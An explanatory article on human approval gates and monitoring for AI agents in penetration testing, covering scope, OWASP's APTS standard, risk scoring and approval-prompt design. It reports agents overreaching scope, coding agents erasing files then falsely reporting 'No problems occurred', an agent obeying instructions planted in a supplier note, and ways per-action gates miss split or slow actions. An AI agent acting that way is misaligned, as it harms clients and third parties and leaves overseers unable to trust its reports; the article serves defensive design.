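# Human approval and live monitoring of AI-proposed actions in penetration testing

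## Penetration-testing tools that propose actions

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses before an attacker does. Since 2023, researchers and security companies have built tools that give part of this work to a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The model reads the test's results so far and proposes the next step, such as a scan or a login attempt. Because these steps act on real machines, sometimes ones a business is relying on at the time, a person, called the operator, usually keeps some control over them. Under human approval, the operator must accept a step before it runs. Under live monitoring, steps run without waiting for approval, and the operator watches and can pause, redirect or stop them.

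*PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides a standard test into five phases. Testers gather information about the target (reconnaissance), probe its machines to see what services they run (scanning), identify which services are weak (vulnerability assessment), use a weakness to get in (exploitation), and find out how far the access reaches and write a report (post-exploitation). In practice, later phases can lead back to earlier ones. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a password found partway through a test can both confirm one weakness and open a route to further machines. Some of those machines may be outside what the owner agreed to have tested.

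### Authorisation and scope

The authorised scope is the set of hosts (machines on a network), networks, methods and hours that the system's owner has opened to testing. The client and tester agree on it before the test begins. They also agree on detailed constraints on how the testers may work, which NIST (2008), the US standards agency, calls rules of engagement. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, a guide for practitioners, lists legal trouble among the possible results of neglecting this preparation. The client can also withdraw permission. Testers must then stop, even if one more attempt would give clearer proof, according to ITU Online's *Understanding The Legal And Ethical Aspects Of Penetration Testing*, a training company's guide.

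Permission matters this much because laws against hacking, such as the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, depend largely on whether the person had authorisation. Suppose a retailer agrees to tests of the addresses 192.0.2.1 to 192.0.2.100, between 22:00 and 04:00, at no more than 50 connection attempts a second. A tester who scans 192.0.2.80 at 23:00 to list its services is doing ordinary work. Adding one digit to the address, to make it 192.0.2.180, sends the same scan to a server owned by a payment company that hasn't agreed to any testing. That scan may be a crime, depending on the country. Scanning the permitted server at 10:00, or at 500 attempts a second, is less clear legally, because the owner agreed to testing but not on those terms. It breaks the agreement and may slow the retailer's tills.

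Overreach is an action directed at something outside the authorised scope. Even a careful human tester can overreach through a typing error, and a tool that picks its own targets can do so in more ways.

### One cycle of an agent

In this setting, an agent is a language model that plans steps and carries them out through software tools. In each cycle, the model receives a written record of the test so far and produces a proposal, which is an action, with its target and parameters, that has not yet run. Software then runs the action and adds the output to the record, which the model reads in the next cycle.

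In the retailer's test, the record might show that 192.0.2.80 answers on the network. The model proposes scanning that host at 50 attempts a second. The scanner returns a list of services, including a configuration page that mentions a database at 192.0.2.180. Examining the database would be outside the test's authorized scope, but it is the obvious next proposal, and nothing in the scanner's output indicates that the database is off limits.

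An approval gate sits between proposal and execution. It is a point at which a proposal cannot run until someone with authority decides on it, and the message that puts the proposal before the operator is the approval prompt. The loop runs perfectly well without one. Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, describe the current autonomous version of PentestGPT, the tool that Deng and colleagues created, in which two model roles and a piece of ordinary code share the work:

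- A "Supervisor" model reads an extract of the record and selects one task, or proposes that the test is complete.
- The code, or controller, validates the plan and releases that single task.
- An "Executor" model runs the task with the available tools and returns the result.
- The controller checks the result before it enters the record. Each observation has to be an exact, unbroken piece of real tool output, so a model's summary of what happened does not count as evidence.

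The controller also enforces the scope. There is a check between proposal and execution, then, but no person makes it.

### Running, approving or watching

The early tools needed a human to run every command. The 2023 version of PentestGPT had three modules, each a separate session with a language model. A Reasoning Module kept a "task tree", an outline of what the test had covered and what remained. A Generation Module turned the next item into exact commands, and a Parsing Module condensed scanner output and web pages. The modules had no access to the target, so a person ran each command and fed the result back. Deng and colleagues tested the system on 13 practice machines, which they divided into 182 sub-tasks. It completed 58.6% more sub-tasks than GPT-4 did when used directly.

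It is hard to tell how much of PentestGPT's success came from its human operator. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) cites a demonstration in which the human worked out, without help from the model, that a firewall was making a tool fail. In *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026), Mayoral-Vilches, who also co-wrote the PentestGPT paper, Rass and colleagues describe the humans in the original design as "command executors, output validators, and strategic correctors". When Lovelace and colleagues reran that design in 2026, their operator ran whatever the model proposed and returned the full output, without validating it, choosing actions, correcting the model or changing the plan. The operator could stop a command after 30 minutes, or sooner if its output showed steady failure, but not because the strategy looked poor.

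That rule makes sense in an experiment meant to measure the model, but in a real engagement it would leave nobody in charge. A person who only types in the tool's commands is not overseeing it, even though they enter every command. Oversight requires someone who is free to refuse a command and knows enough about the scope to have a reason to refuse.

Designers soon removed the need for a person to type in the model's commands. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 81 papers in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* and dated the change to 2023 and 2024, when new systems gave the model direct access to scanners and command lines. PentestGPT made the same change. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues note that by January 2026 its version 1.0.0 could carry out tasks without human intervention. Lovelace and colleagues compared the two generations on three practice machines. The autonomous one,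 with Claude Opus 4.8, solved all three, and the old one, with the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, solved one. Because the models differed as well as the designs, the comparison does not show how much of the gap came from relaying commands through a person.

When a tool can execute its own commands, its design determines the human's role. The operator may have to approve each proposal. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a version of this for AI agents in general, in which every proposed action enters a queue and a human approves, rejects or modifies it before anything runs. In a looser variant, the human approves a whole plan or batch of actions, which the agent then carries out alone. This reduces the number of approval prompts but fits penetration testing rather awkwardly, because the result of one step often determines the target of the next. An operator who approves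 "map the network and test whatever answers" has approved targets before anyone knows what they are.

Under live monitoring, the operator watches and can intervene, but a proposed action runs if the operator does nothing, whereas an approval gate holds it until the operator responds. A scan that takes three seconds is over before most people have read the line announcing it.

Approving actions and watching them live both depend on attention, which can fail through approval fatigue, a decline in care after many similar prompts, or automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without enough checking. Automation bias can affect the first prompt as easily as later ones.

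### The OWASP standard

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, published the *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (APTS), a voluntary set of rules for these tools, in April 2026. It covers both commercial products and tools that companies build for themselves. APTS sets out what a platform must do to operate safely, but not how to test. A companion document from the Cloud Security Alliance, APAS, addresses whether anyone can rely on the results. In November 2026, OWASP's project page for APTS still listed 0.1.0 as the latest version and classed the project as an incubator, OWASP's label for young projects, so requirement numbers and wording may well change.

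OWASP's *APTS* has 173 requirements in eight domains, according to its overview. The domains are graduated autonomy (28 requirements), scope enforcement (26), manipulation resistance (23), supply chain trust (22), safety controls (20), auditability (20), human oversight (19) and reporting (15). Manipulation resistance covers text on the target system that could mislead the agent, such as a notice on a web page that the scope now includes a production database.

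A platform can meet the standard at one of three tiers. Tier 1 has 72 requirements and is meant to ensure that the platform stays in scope, stops immediately on command and leaves an audit trail. Tier 2 adds 85 requirements, mostly for transparency and for findings that outsiders can verify. Tier 3 adds 16 more, for critical infrastructure and the most autonomous operation.

Separately from the tiers, APTS has four levels for how much the tool does unaided. The personal blog post *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* (2026) describes these levels plainly, and its description matches the titles of OWASP's requirements.

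| Level | What the tool does on its own | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| L1, assisted | Runs one technique, then stops | Chooses target, technique and parameters |
| L2, supervised | Chains techniques within one phase | Approves the move to the next phase, such as from reconnaissance to exploitation |
| L3, semi-autonomous | Carries out complete attack chains inside fixed boundaries | Sets the boundaries beforehand and responds to alerts |
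| L4, autonomous | Runs campaigns against many targets and discovers new ones | Reviews periodic summaries |

OWASP makes approval gates mandatory at L1 and L2, but as the blog describes them, neither level has a human approve the tool's own proposals one at a time. At L1 the human has already chosen the action, so the tool has little to propose. At L2 several scans of one target can run on a single approval. L3 relies on boundaries and live monitoring. At L4 the human may read about an action days after it happened.

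The blog also describes L4 as contradictory, because the tool must find and include new targets while APTS requires a scope that the agent cannot alter. The two requirements can coexist if the owner fixes an outer boundary and the tool chooses targets only inside it. However, OWASP's title for the L4 requirement, "Dynamic Scope Adjustment and Target Discovery", suggests that the scope itself may change.

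No body certifies conformance to APTS. OWASP charges no fee, requires no outside audit and accepts a vendor's assessment of its own product, so a claim of conformance may rest only on the vendor's word. *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* adds that nearly everyone who wrote the standard worked for Astra Security, which sells an autonomous testing platform, and advises treating it as "a strong first draft from a biased source". SecuritySenses' *A Discussion on OWASP Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard (APTS)* (2026) also credits Astra's team with starting the project, under OWASP's governance. This origin is a reason to check whether the requirements favour one product, but the four levels are still useful as vocabulary.

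Other scales are also in use, and their level numbers do not match, so a buyer can learn very little from a product's stated level unless the scale is named. In APTS, a level 2 tool attacks under supervision. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a level 2 tool, such as PentestGPT, only plans and neither scans nor exploits. The Cloud Security Alliance's general scale uses level 2 for approval of whole plans. The security firm behind Securify's *COAST* has a six-level scale that starts at zero.

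### What practitioners report

Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience about how they work with language models. They circulated the questionnaire through public cybersecurity communities and peer sharing, without payment. People who already like language models may have been more likely to respond. All but seven responses came from internet addresses in mainland China. About 62% of respondents worked in security roles, and the median respondent had three years of hands-on experience.

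In the previous year, 159 of the 167 had used a language model in testing. Of these users, 54.1% mainly used general coding agents such as Claude Code, and 21.4% mainly used agents made for penetration testing. Many testers therefore work with coding tools, which is one reason evidence about approval prompts in those tools is somewhat relevant here.

Yu and colleagues sorted the users by their main way of dividing the work, and asked which problems they met most often.

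| Main way of working | Who decides the next step | Users | Named scope or safety-boundary problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local assistance | The human, who also conducts the test | 18 | 5.6% |
| Subtask delegation | The human, who hands over one task at a time | 27 | 25.9% |
| Joint decision making | Human and model together | 54 | 16.7% |
| Goal-level delegation | The model, within a goal, scope and constraints that the human sets | 60 | 43.3% |

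Those who delegate whole goals complained most often about scope and safety boundaries. One explained that the boundaries can get lost when the tool compresses earlier context during a long session, and that a model may not follow them consistently even when they are still in the context.

The category behind the 43.3% figure includes risky or destructive operations as well as out-of-scope targets, and it counts actions that the model only suggested. Respondents could name only two problems, so a problem can rank higher because others have become less troublesome. Unreliable attack code, for example, bothered 18.3% of this group and between 37% and 39% of the others. The figures also do not rise steadily with delegation, and the people who delegate whole goals were the most likely to report few or no problems (15%). Still, the general direction agrees with a controlled experiment by the same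 researchers, in which overreach was far more common among testers who had a model than among those who did not.

Most users still intervene, with 69.2% saying their tools need it at key decision points, 14.5% reporting frequent intervention and 3.1% continuous intervention. The other 13.2% reported none. Of the 60 users who delegate whole goals, 46 still had to intervene to some degree. The answers don't distinguish tools that stopped to ask from operators who noticed something and interrupted, so they don't show how much of the intervention came from approval gates.

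Yu and colleagues also asked all 167 respondents to imagine a tool that could technically complete an entire test alone, and 142 (85%) would still keep humans involved. Many of them earn their living in security and have an interest in that answer, but their reasons were fairly specific. Of the 142, 65.5% cited control of risk and safety boundaries, and 53.5% cited checking the results. One respondent's team had deliberately slowed its move to full automation because current models "can be very aggressive and are hard to control". The team considered its boundary controls fairly mature but still ran into trouble on long tasks where the client's business had to keep running.

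## Which proposals stop for human approval

Most of the testers whom Yu and colleagues surveyed said that their tools need intervention at key decision points. Someone has to settle in advance which points those are, because an agent produces proposals too quickly for anyone to sort them by hand. The platform can run a proposal, hold it for a human or refuse it. OWASP spreads the rules for this choice over several domains of APTS, and put in order they come to roughly this:

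1. The software compares the target, method and time with the authorised scope. It refuses a proposal that falls outside, and asks a human about one that it can't place.
2. It checks the tool and its settings against fixed lists of what the agent may and may not use, and refuses anything the lists rule out.
3. It rates the harm that the action could do.
4. It adds that rating to a running total for recent actions.
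5. If the rating or the total is high enough, it sends an approval prompt to someone with the authority to answer. Otherwise the action runs.

In the retailer's test, a proposal to scan the payment company's server at 192.0.2.180 should end at step 1, without a prompt. The operator can't make that scan lawful by approving it, since only the server's owner can authorise testing. A prompt would only create the risk that a tired operator approves the scan. If the payment company later agrees in writing, someone can change the scope and let the agent propose the scan again.

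For step 2, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends a blocklist of destructive commands that nothing can bypass. OWASP's *Safety Controls*, an advisory guide to the APTS domain of that name, recommends an allowlist, which names the permitted tools and limits their settings. A blocklist misses any harmful command that its writers did not think of. An allowlist avoids this problem unless it permits a general command line, which lets the model run any command.

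### Rating a proposal

Checking an address against a range is easy, but scope can be uncertain in other ways. Suppose the retailer also agrees to tests of its web shop by name, and the name points to 192.0.2.40 at 22:00 and to a hosting company's machine at 23:00. The agreement doesn't settle whether the hosting company's machine is in scope, so a person should check. APTS requirement HO-013 covers such cases by basing escalation on confidence. Its value depends on where the confidence figure comes from, because an agent that reports high confidence in a wrong answer about who owns a machine won't trigger the gate.

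Security specialists usually sort harm into loss of confidentiality (the wrong people can read data), integrity (someone or something has altered it) and availability (the system stops working). OWASP suggests four or five impact tiers, from informational to critical, and recommends that the platform rate each technique before it runs. One of its sample records describes a test that slowed a payment database for 15 minutes and scores it "CIA 2/9/7", presumably in the order confidentiality, integrity, availability. The guide doesn't explain the scale or how three scores become one tier. A slowdown affects availability, so the 9 for integrity is odd. Platforms could follow this advice and still put the same scan in different tiers.

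The target matters as well as the action. According to Astra, a vendor of autonomous testing, the standard sorts machines into Critical, Production, Non-Production and Unknown. A scan at 50 attempts a second may have little effect on a spare server but disrupt a server that runs the tills. Many machines that an agent discovers during a test will start as Unknown, and a cautious platform would treat them as Production until someone identifies them. OWASP also advises raising an action's tier where a breach of health, payment or privacy rules would bring heavier penalties.

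Whether an action can be undone may depend on what was saved beforehand, and even a reversible action can cause harm. OWASP's guide counts new accounts, firewall changes and extra privileges as reversible, provided that the platform records the system's state before and after. Deleted data can't be recovered without a copy. The guide also warns that the scripts that undo changes can fail partway unnoticed. Praetorian's *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing*, a security company's terms for its own service, requires the client's explicit approval before testers create an account or change a password. Both actions can be undone, but a changed password can lock an employee out in the meantime.

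General advice on AI agents needs some adjustment for penetration testing, where read-only actions are not reliably safe. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon Web Services, lets read-only operations run without approval, requires one reviewer for low-risk changes and sets stricter approval for anything riskier. But a scan can overload its target without changing anything on it, and reading a third party's database may be a crime.

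The AWS guidance also advises against relying on a language model to rate a request's risk if that model reads the same untrusted material that shaped the request, because text in that material could lead it to rate the request as harmless. AWS therefore recommends that fixed rules make the final decision, with a model's rating as an optional addition. This advice suits penetration testing well because the agent continually reads text from its targets.

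### What APTS requires

These ten APTS requirements relate most directly to gates. Each is listed with the conformance tier at which it becomes mandatory.

| Requirement | OWASP's title | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| HO-001 | Mandatory Pre-Approval Gates for Autonomy Levels L1 and L2 | Tier 1 |
| HO-004 | Authority Delegation Matrix | Tier 1 |
| HO-010 | Mandatory Human Decision Points Before Irreversible Actions | Tier 1 |
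| HO-011 | Unexpected Findings Escalation Framework | Tier 1 |
| HO-012 | Impact Threshold Breach Escalation | Tier 1 |
| HO-013 | Confidence-Based Escalation (Scope Uncertainty) | Tier 1 |
| HO-014 | Legal and Compliance Escalation Triggers | Tier 1 |
| SC-001 | Impact Classification and CIA Scoring | Tier 1 |
| SC-006 | Threshold Escalation Workflow (Automated → Approval → Prohibited) | Tier 2 |
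| SC-007 | Cumulative Risk Scoring with Time-Based Decay | Tier 2 |

A platform at Tier 1, the lowest tier, must therefore rate impact and have gates, but it does not need the graduated workflow of SC-006 or the running total of SC-007. This means a product can conform without adding up risk over time.

HO-010 is the broadest gate requirement because its title, unlike that of HO-001, doesn't limit it to the lower autonomy levels. A tool that otherwise runs unattended would still have to stop before an irreversible step. *Disclosure and Mitigation of AI Influence on Operator Decisions* (jorgeraad, 2026), which OWASP accepted into the standard's advisory appendix, also describes HO-010 as requiring a human decision before irreversible actions, and HO-005 as requiring an audit trail of approval decisions.

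For SC-006, OWASP suggests these defaults, which a platform may change:

| Impact of the action | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Informational or low | Nobody; it runs | None needed |
| Medium | A person with standard authority | 15 minutes |
| High | A person with elevated authority | 30 minutes |
| Critical | A senior person, with live confirmation from the operator | Confirmation in real time |

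None of these tiers is prohibited, despite the word "Prohibited" in the title of SC-006, and even a critical action can go ahead if a senior person agrees. Outright refusal has to come from scope checks, the lists of permitted and forbidden actions, and fixed limits such as the maximum amount of data one action may send.

An approval gate also needs a rule for what happens when nobody answers. APTS covers this in HO-003, on timeouts and "default-safe behavior". According to Astra, HO-003 sets 15-minute windows for decisions on exploitation and on lateral movement (going from one compromised machine to another). That is shorter than the guide's 30 minutes for high-impact actions, but the guide refers readers to HO-003 for the binding rules. Legal triggers are handled more strictly still, and the platform is supposed to stop at once and preserve the evidence. For agents in general, AWS recommends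 blocking the operation when nobody answers, or passing the question to another reviewer first.

When the time limit for approval is long, an action may no longer be in scope by the time someone approves it. CodeWall's *Guardrails*, the documentation for a commercial testing product, describes a tool that pauses between phases and cancels the run if no one answers within 24 hours. The retailer allows testing only between 22:00 and 04:00. If the tool asks at 03:50 and the operator approves at 10:00, a scan that was permissible when the agent proposed it would run during the trading day. The platform therefore has to check scope both before and after approval.

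### Who may approve

An authority matrix is a table of who may decide what. HO-004 requires one from the lowest tier up. For the retailer's test, the matrix might let the operator approve scans of ordinary servers at up to 50 attempts a second, but require the testing team's leader to approve anything that touches the till servers. Only the retailer's named contact could extend the hours. The matrix would have no entry for 192.0.2.180, because nobody at either company can approve that scan.

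The approver therefore doesn't have to be the operator. Praetorian asks for approval from someone with decision-making authority, and includes the risks and expected outcomes in its request. The client knows better than any tester which server the business can't lose that night. But the client's contact may be asleep at 02:00, when a request with a 15-minute limit will usually end in refusal. Refusal is safe but wastes much of a six-hour window, so the people who write the matrix should name a deputy who will be awake.

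A related kind of matrix covers how much an agent may do without asking. Zeltser's *Security Autonomy Matrix* gives each security workflow a row that records the agent's level of autonomy, who is accountable for it and when that autonomy expires. SANS, a security training organisation, describes the same scheme using the example of an agent that removes suspicious messages. The agent starts under supervision and gains autonomy if its record supports it, but could lose that autonomy by, for example, removing two legitimate messages in a quarter. A major change to the model can also prompt a new decision, because the agent earned its record with the earlier version.

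The expiry date is easy to apply to penetration testing, since every test has an end. The track record is harder to apply, because an agent's good behavior on one client's network is little evidence of how it will behave on another's, where different machines are fragile.

Buyers can check whether any of this exists outside a vendor's documentation. OWASP's *Evidence Request Checklist* suggests asking for one sample approval record for a higher-risk action and one sample escalation or alert record.

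### Adding up risk over time

A rating for each proposal takes no account of how many others came before it. A running total does, and if it fades with time, a burst of activity at 22:00 won't hold up the test until morning. One simple way to write it is:

R(new) = R(old) × 2^(−elapsed time ÷ half-life) + score

Here R is the running total, the score is that of the latest action, and the half-life is the time an old total takes to lose half its value. This form of the formula and the numbers that follow are illustrative.

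Suppose each action scores 2, the agent acts every 10 minutes, the running total has a half-life of 30 minutes, and the platform requires human approval once the total passes 7. The total shrinks to about 79% of its value between actions. The totals after each action are 2.0, 3.6, 4.8, 5.8, 6.6 and 7.3, so the sixth action stops for approval 50 minutes after the first, even though none of the six would have stopped on its own score.

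If the agent acts every 20 minutes instead, the total never rises above 5.4 and the gate never closes, however long the test lasts. With these numbers, any steady gap longer than about 15 minutes has the same effect. In practice, the half-life determines how slowly an agent has to act for the gate to stay open.

OWASP gives a similar formula for SC-007, in which an action's score decays as score × e^(−λt), with t in hours. It recommends a λ of 0.1 for standard tests and 0.05 for sensitive environments, which give half-lives of about 7 and 14 hours, far longer than the 30 minutes above. With a λ of 0.1, the fourth action would pass the threshold of 7 whether the agent acted every 10 minutes or every 20.

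The same guide also gives an example in which actions more than five minutes old count at half weight, but under its own formula an action keeps over 99% of its weight after five minutes. The guide also sets no threshold for the total. Readers learn little from a vendor's citation of SC-007 unless the vendor also states the half-life, the threshold and when the total returns to zero.

OWASP recommends resetting the risk total to zero after four hours without new risk and at the end of each phase. The reset between phases is questionable because it clears the total just as the test moves from scanning machines to breaking into them. At L2, a human must approve that change of phase, so someone reviews it before the total resets, but L3 doesn't require this.

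Designers also need to decide whether an approval clears the total. In the worked example, suppose the operator approves the sixth action and the total stays where it is. Ten minutes later, the seventh action raises it to 7.8 and triggers a new prompt. Every later action also triggers one. If approval clears the total, prompts come about once an hour. This is easier for the operator, but one hasty approval then lets the agent act for about another hour without a prompt.

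### What one approval covers

The number of prompts depends on how much each approval covers. Suppose an agent makes 600 proposals in an eight-hour test. If all of them stop for approval, the operator faces a prompt every 48 seconds, and spending 20 seconds on each would take three hours and 20 minutes. If 5% of them stop, there are 30 prompts, one every 16 minutes on average, and spending two minutes on each would take an hour. Real prompts would come in clusters, since an agent that has found something promising tends to propose several risky steps in a row.

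Reviewing fewer proposals helps only if the harmful ones are among the 30, since the other 570 run without human approval. AWS warns that sending every action to a human produces rubber-stamp approvals, but gives no measurements of how quickly this happens.

In the early PentestGPT, every command went through a person. Current products are more selective. CodeWall has an optional gate that sorts individual commands by pattern. It always blocks destructive commands and requires approval for others, such as password-guessing tools and aggressive scanning scripts. It requires approval only in the phases for validating and exploiting weaknesses, so an aggressive scan during reconnaissance would not need it.

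Other companies choose gates by technique. DXSense advertises a pause before every lateral move, privilege escalation and destructive step. Praetorian's more detailed list covers accounts and passwords, interference with network traffic, the removal of security software, and password guessing beyond a stated threshold. These gates are easy to explain to a client, who can read the list before signing, but they depend on the software recognising a technique even when the agent proposes it in an unfamiliar form.

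CodeWall also offers gates between its five phases, which would mean at most five prompts per run. The client can let reconnaissance and analysis proceed and require approval only before exploitation. That approval then covers every target and command in the exploitation phase, unless the command gate is also on. Both gates are off by default, so a customer who changes nothing gets scope checks and blocked commands but no approval prompts, whereas the gates in L1 and L2 are mandatory.

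A human can approve the whole plan in one prompt. Astra notes that APTS encourages buyers to ask whether a vendor can show a preliminary test plan before any offensive action. Seeing the plan is useful, especially for spotting a wrong address range or the wrong hours, but targets the agent finds later still need separate approval.

Operators can also approve a pattern once and let matching proposals through without further approval. AWS calls this a persistent trust grant and advises limiting each one to a specific command, resource or range of settings. For the retailer, a sensible grant might cover service scans of 192.0.2.1 to 192.0.2.100, at up to 50 attempts a second, until 04:00. A grant for "all scans" would remove human approval from a whole class of actions, and AWS advises against issuing such grants. It also recommends that high-risk actions either be ineligible for persistent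 grants or require periodic reconfirmation.

Criminals and spies also have to decide which AI actions need human approval, though they have no client to protect. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it judged to be Chinese state-sponsored had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. It said humans stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign, including the move from reconnaissance to exploitation.

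### Harmless steps that add up

A gate that checks one action at a time can approve several actions that are harmful together. Suppose the agent scans four of the retailer's servers at once, each at 50 attempts a second. Each scan looks acceptable alone, but together they make 200 attempts a second, four times what the retailer agreed to. If all four servers rely on the same stock database, the tills may slow down. An agent can split an action this way without intending to avoid the gate, because four small tasks are easier to manage than one large one.

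Keeping a running total of impact solves this case. OWASP recommends setting rate limits for each host, each group of machines and the whole test, mapping which systems depend on one another, and having the escalation workflow respond to cumulative impact. The total omits any action that nobody has scored, and OWASP lists failing to classify low-severity actions among the common mistakes.

Other sequences are harmful because of how the steps combine, and a running total of scores does little to catch them. For example, the agent lists the services on 192.0.2.80. It reads a page there that names the backup server, 192.0.2.90, and another that says the nightly backup runs at 02:00. At that time, it proposes scanning 192.0.2.90 at 50 attempts a second. All four steps are in scope, within the agreed hours and low in impact, so they add no more to the total than any other four low-scoring steps.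 But the scan slows the server while it is copying the day's sales, and the backup fails.

Gates tied to events can catch some of these sequences. The platform might stop at the first contact with a new machine, the first use of a password found during the test, or the first step into another part of the network, whatever the score. DXSense's pause before lateral movement is one such gate. In the backup example, stopping at the first contact with 192.0.2.90 would send the scan to a person for review, but that person would also need to see the earlier steps to understand the problem. AWS suggests including frequency, time of day and recent anomalies in the risk rules. A time-of-day rule would have flagged this scan only if someone had given the platform the backup schedule.

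## What the approval prompt shows the operator

When a gate stops the scan of the retailer's backup server at 02:00, the operator has to judge it from the approval prompt and whatever they remember of the test. To decide well, they need to know:

- the exact action and its parameters, such as 50 connection attempts a second
- the target, and whether it is inside the authorised scope
- what the action will probably do to the target and to anything that depends on it
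- whether anyone can undo that effect
- the evidence that led the agent to propose it
- the alternatives, such as a slower scan, a later one or none at all

Users of coding agents get similar advice. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) suggests asking five questions before approving a command that someone else wrote: which files, account or host does it touch, is it reversible, does it name its target or rely on a broad pattern, could its output include a password, and could a read-only command get the same information first? In the interviews and survey behind *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners also cared whether an action matched what they had wanted and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

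OWASP requires platforms to record some of this information. Requirement AR-006, which applies from Tier 1, covers the agent's reasoning and the alternatives it evaluated. AR-007, which applies from Tier 2, covers a risk assessment before the action runs. Both belong to the auditability domain, so a platform could presumably satisfy them with a log that the operator never opens during the test.

### What a command leaves out

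Coding agents usually put the command itself in the prompt, but the command's effect can depend on files that the prompt doesn't show. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. The agent proposes "make clean && make", a common way to do this. A separate file in the project determines what "clean" deletes, so the user sees the same command whether it removes the source code and its history or only files that the computer can regenerate.

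A command can also contain everything the user needs to know but be written so that few people can read it quickly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an approval prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The prompt shows a short script that checks whether a file exists, edits it and searches the result. The script's only effect is to replace one word in that file.

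A command in a penetration test may refer to values that the approval prompt doesn't show. Suppose the prompt shows "scan --targets hosts.txt --profile standard". The operator can't tell which addresses are in the file, or whether the standard profile makes 50 attempts a second or 500. The platform can replace each reference with its current value, so that the prompt lists the addresses and the rate. If the target is a name, the prompt can also show which machine the name points to at that moment.

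The operator then knows what the agent will send, but not how the target will respond. For coding agents, Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and summarises the effects in a report about 99% smaller than the raw record. A language model, not a person, then decides whether to keep the changes or restore the earlier state. The copy has no outside network access because effects outside it cannot be undone. Nearly everything a penetration test does has such effects, so the operator has to rely on a prediction, and the prompt should label it as a prediction.

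### Reports of agents damaging files

Zhong and colleagues also studied what happens when approval fails, using 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) came from issues on GitHub, the code-hosting site. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of security flaws (11). They excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand to define their categories, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

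Problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80, the actions were approved automatically, often because the user had switched on a mode that skips every prompt. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it named a script but didn't show what the script would do. Some reports fall into both categories.

These numbers don't measure how often approval fails. A user who reads a prompt and refuses a destructive command has little reason to file a bug report, and nobody knows how many prompts users answered without trouble. The 80 cases of automatic approval also provide little direct evidence about prompt content, since there was often no prompt to read. Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to approve everything. That is plausible, but nobody can separate the effect of poor prompts from the effect of too many prompts using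 reports written after an accident.

The reports are better evidence about what a prompt should contain. For the 207 that described actual harm or a demonstrated attack, Zhong and colleagues recorded how the agent reacted and whether the user could recover. Where the reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and gave a false account in another 11%. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. An agent that misreports its past actions is a poor source for the effects of its next one, so the prompt should get that description from another source. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved a permanent loss and another 29% took substantial work to repair, which is a good reason for the prompt to show on a separate line whether the action can be undone.

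### Showing the combined consequence

A prompt can describe the next action accurately and still leave out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent follows instructions planted in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name is ordinary, so only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's restriction.

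To deal with such cases, Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger (CCL). It follows four principles:

- Quote the user's original restriction word for word.
- Show the actual tool, file and recipient, taken from the system's records instead of the agent's paraphrase.
- Put the combined effect of the action and the relevant earlier steps into one statement.
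- Link that statement to the events that support it, and show any gaps in the evidence.

In the invoice case, the reviewer reads in the statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. This isn't labeled as a violation, so the reviewer has to compare it with the restriction at the top of the screen.

The information comes from a monitor that never reads the agent's account of its own work. The monitor records each action the agent takes and keeps a history of where every file's contents came from. If the agent writes a file z from inputs x₁ to xₖ, the history of z includes the histories of all of them:

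L(z) ⊇ L(x₁) ∪ … ∪ L(xₖ)

This rule can overstate what a file contains, because the agent may have read an input without copying anything from it, but no sensitive source drops out of the history unnoticed. Before an important action, the monitor compares the predicted effect with the user's restrictions and classifies the action as allowed, a violation or unknown. It chooses "unknown" when the records are incomplete, so that missing evidence isn't taken as a sign that the action is safe.

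Hossain and colleagues tested the screen on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. They split the volunteers evenly among four interfaces, and each volunteer made 12 decisions about office tasks such as email, shared documents and purchasing. Half of the proposals broke the user's restrictions.

| What the prompt showed | Bad proposals approved | Legitimate proposals approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision | Workload score |
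|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Description and exact parameters | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| As above, plus the restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| CCL, with the same facts as the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

The catch rate, the share of bad proposals that reviewers blocked, rose from 45% with the short description to about 76% with CCL. Most of the gain came from giving reviewers the facts at all. The evidence that arranging those facts around a consequence helps further is weaker. After adjustment, reviewers using CCL approved 7.9 percentage points fewer bad proposals than those using the log, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so CCL may have made no difference to those decisions. When the violation depended on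 a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 bad proposals with each interface.

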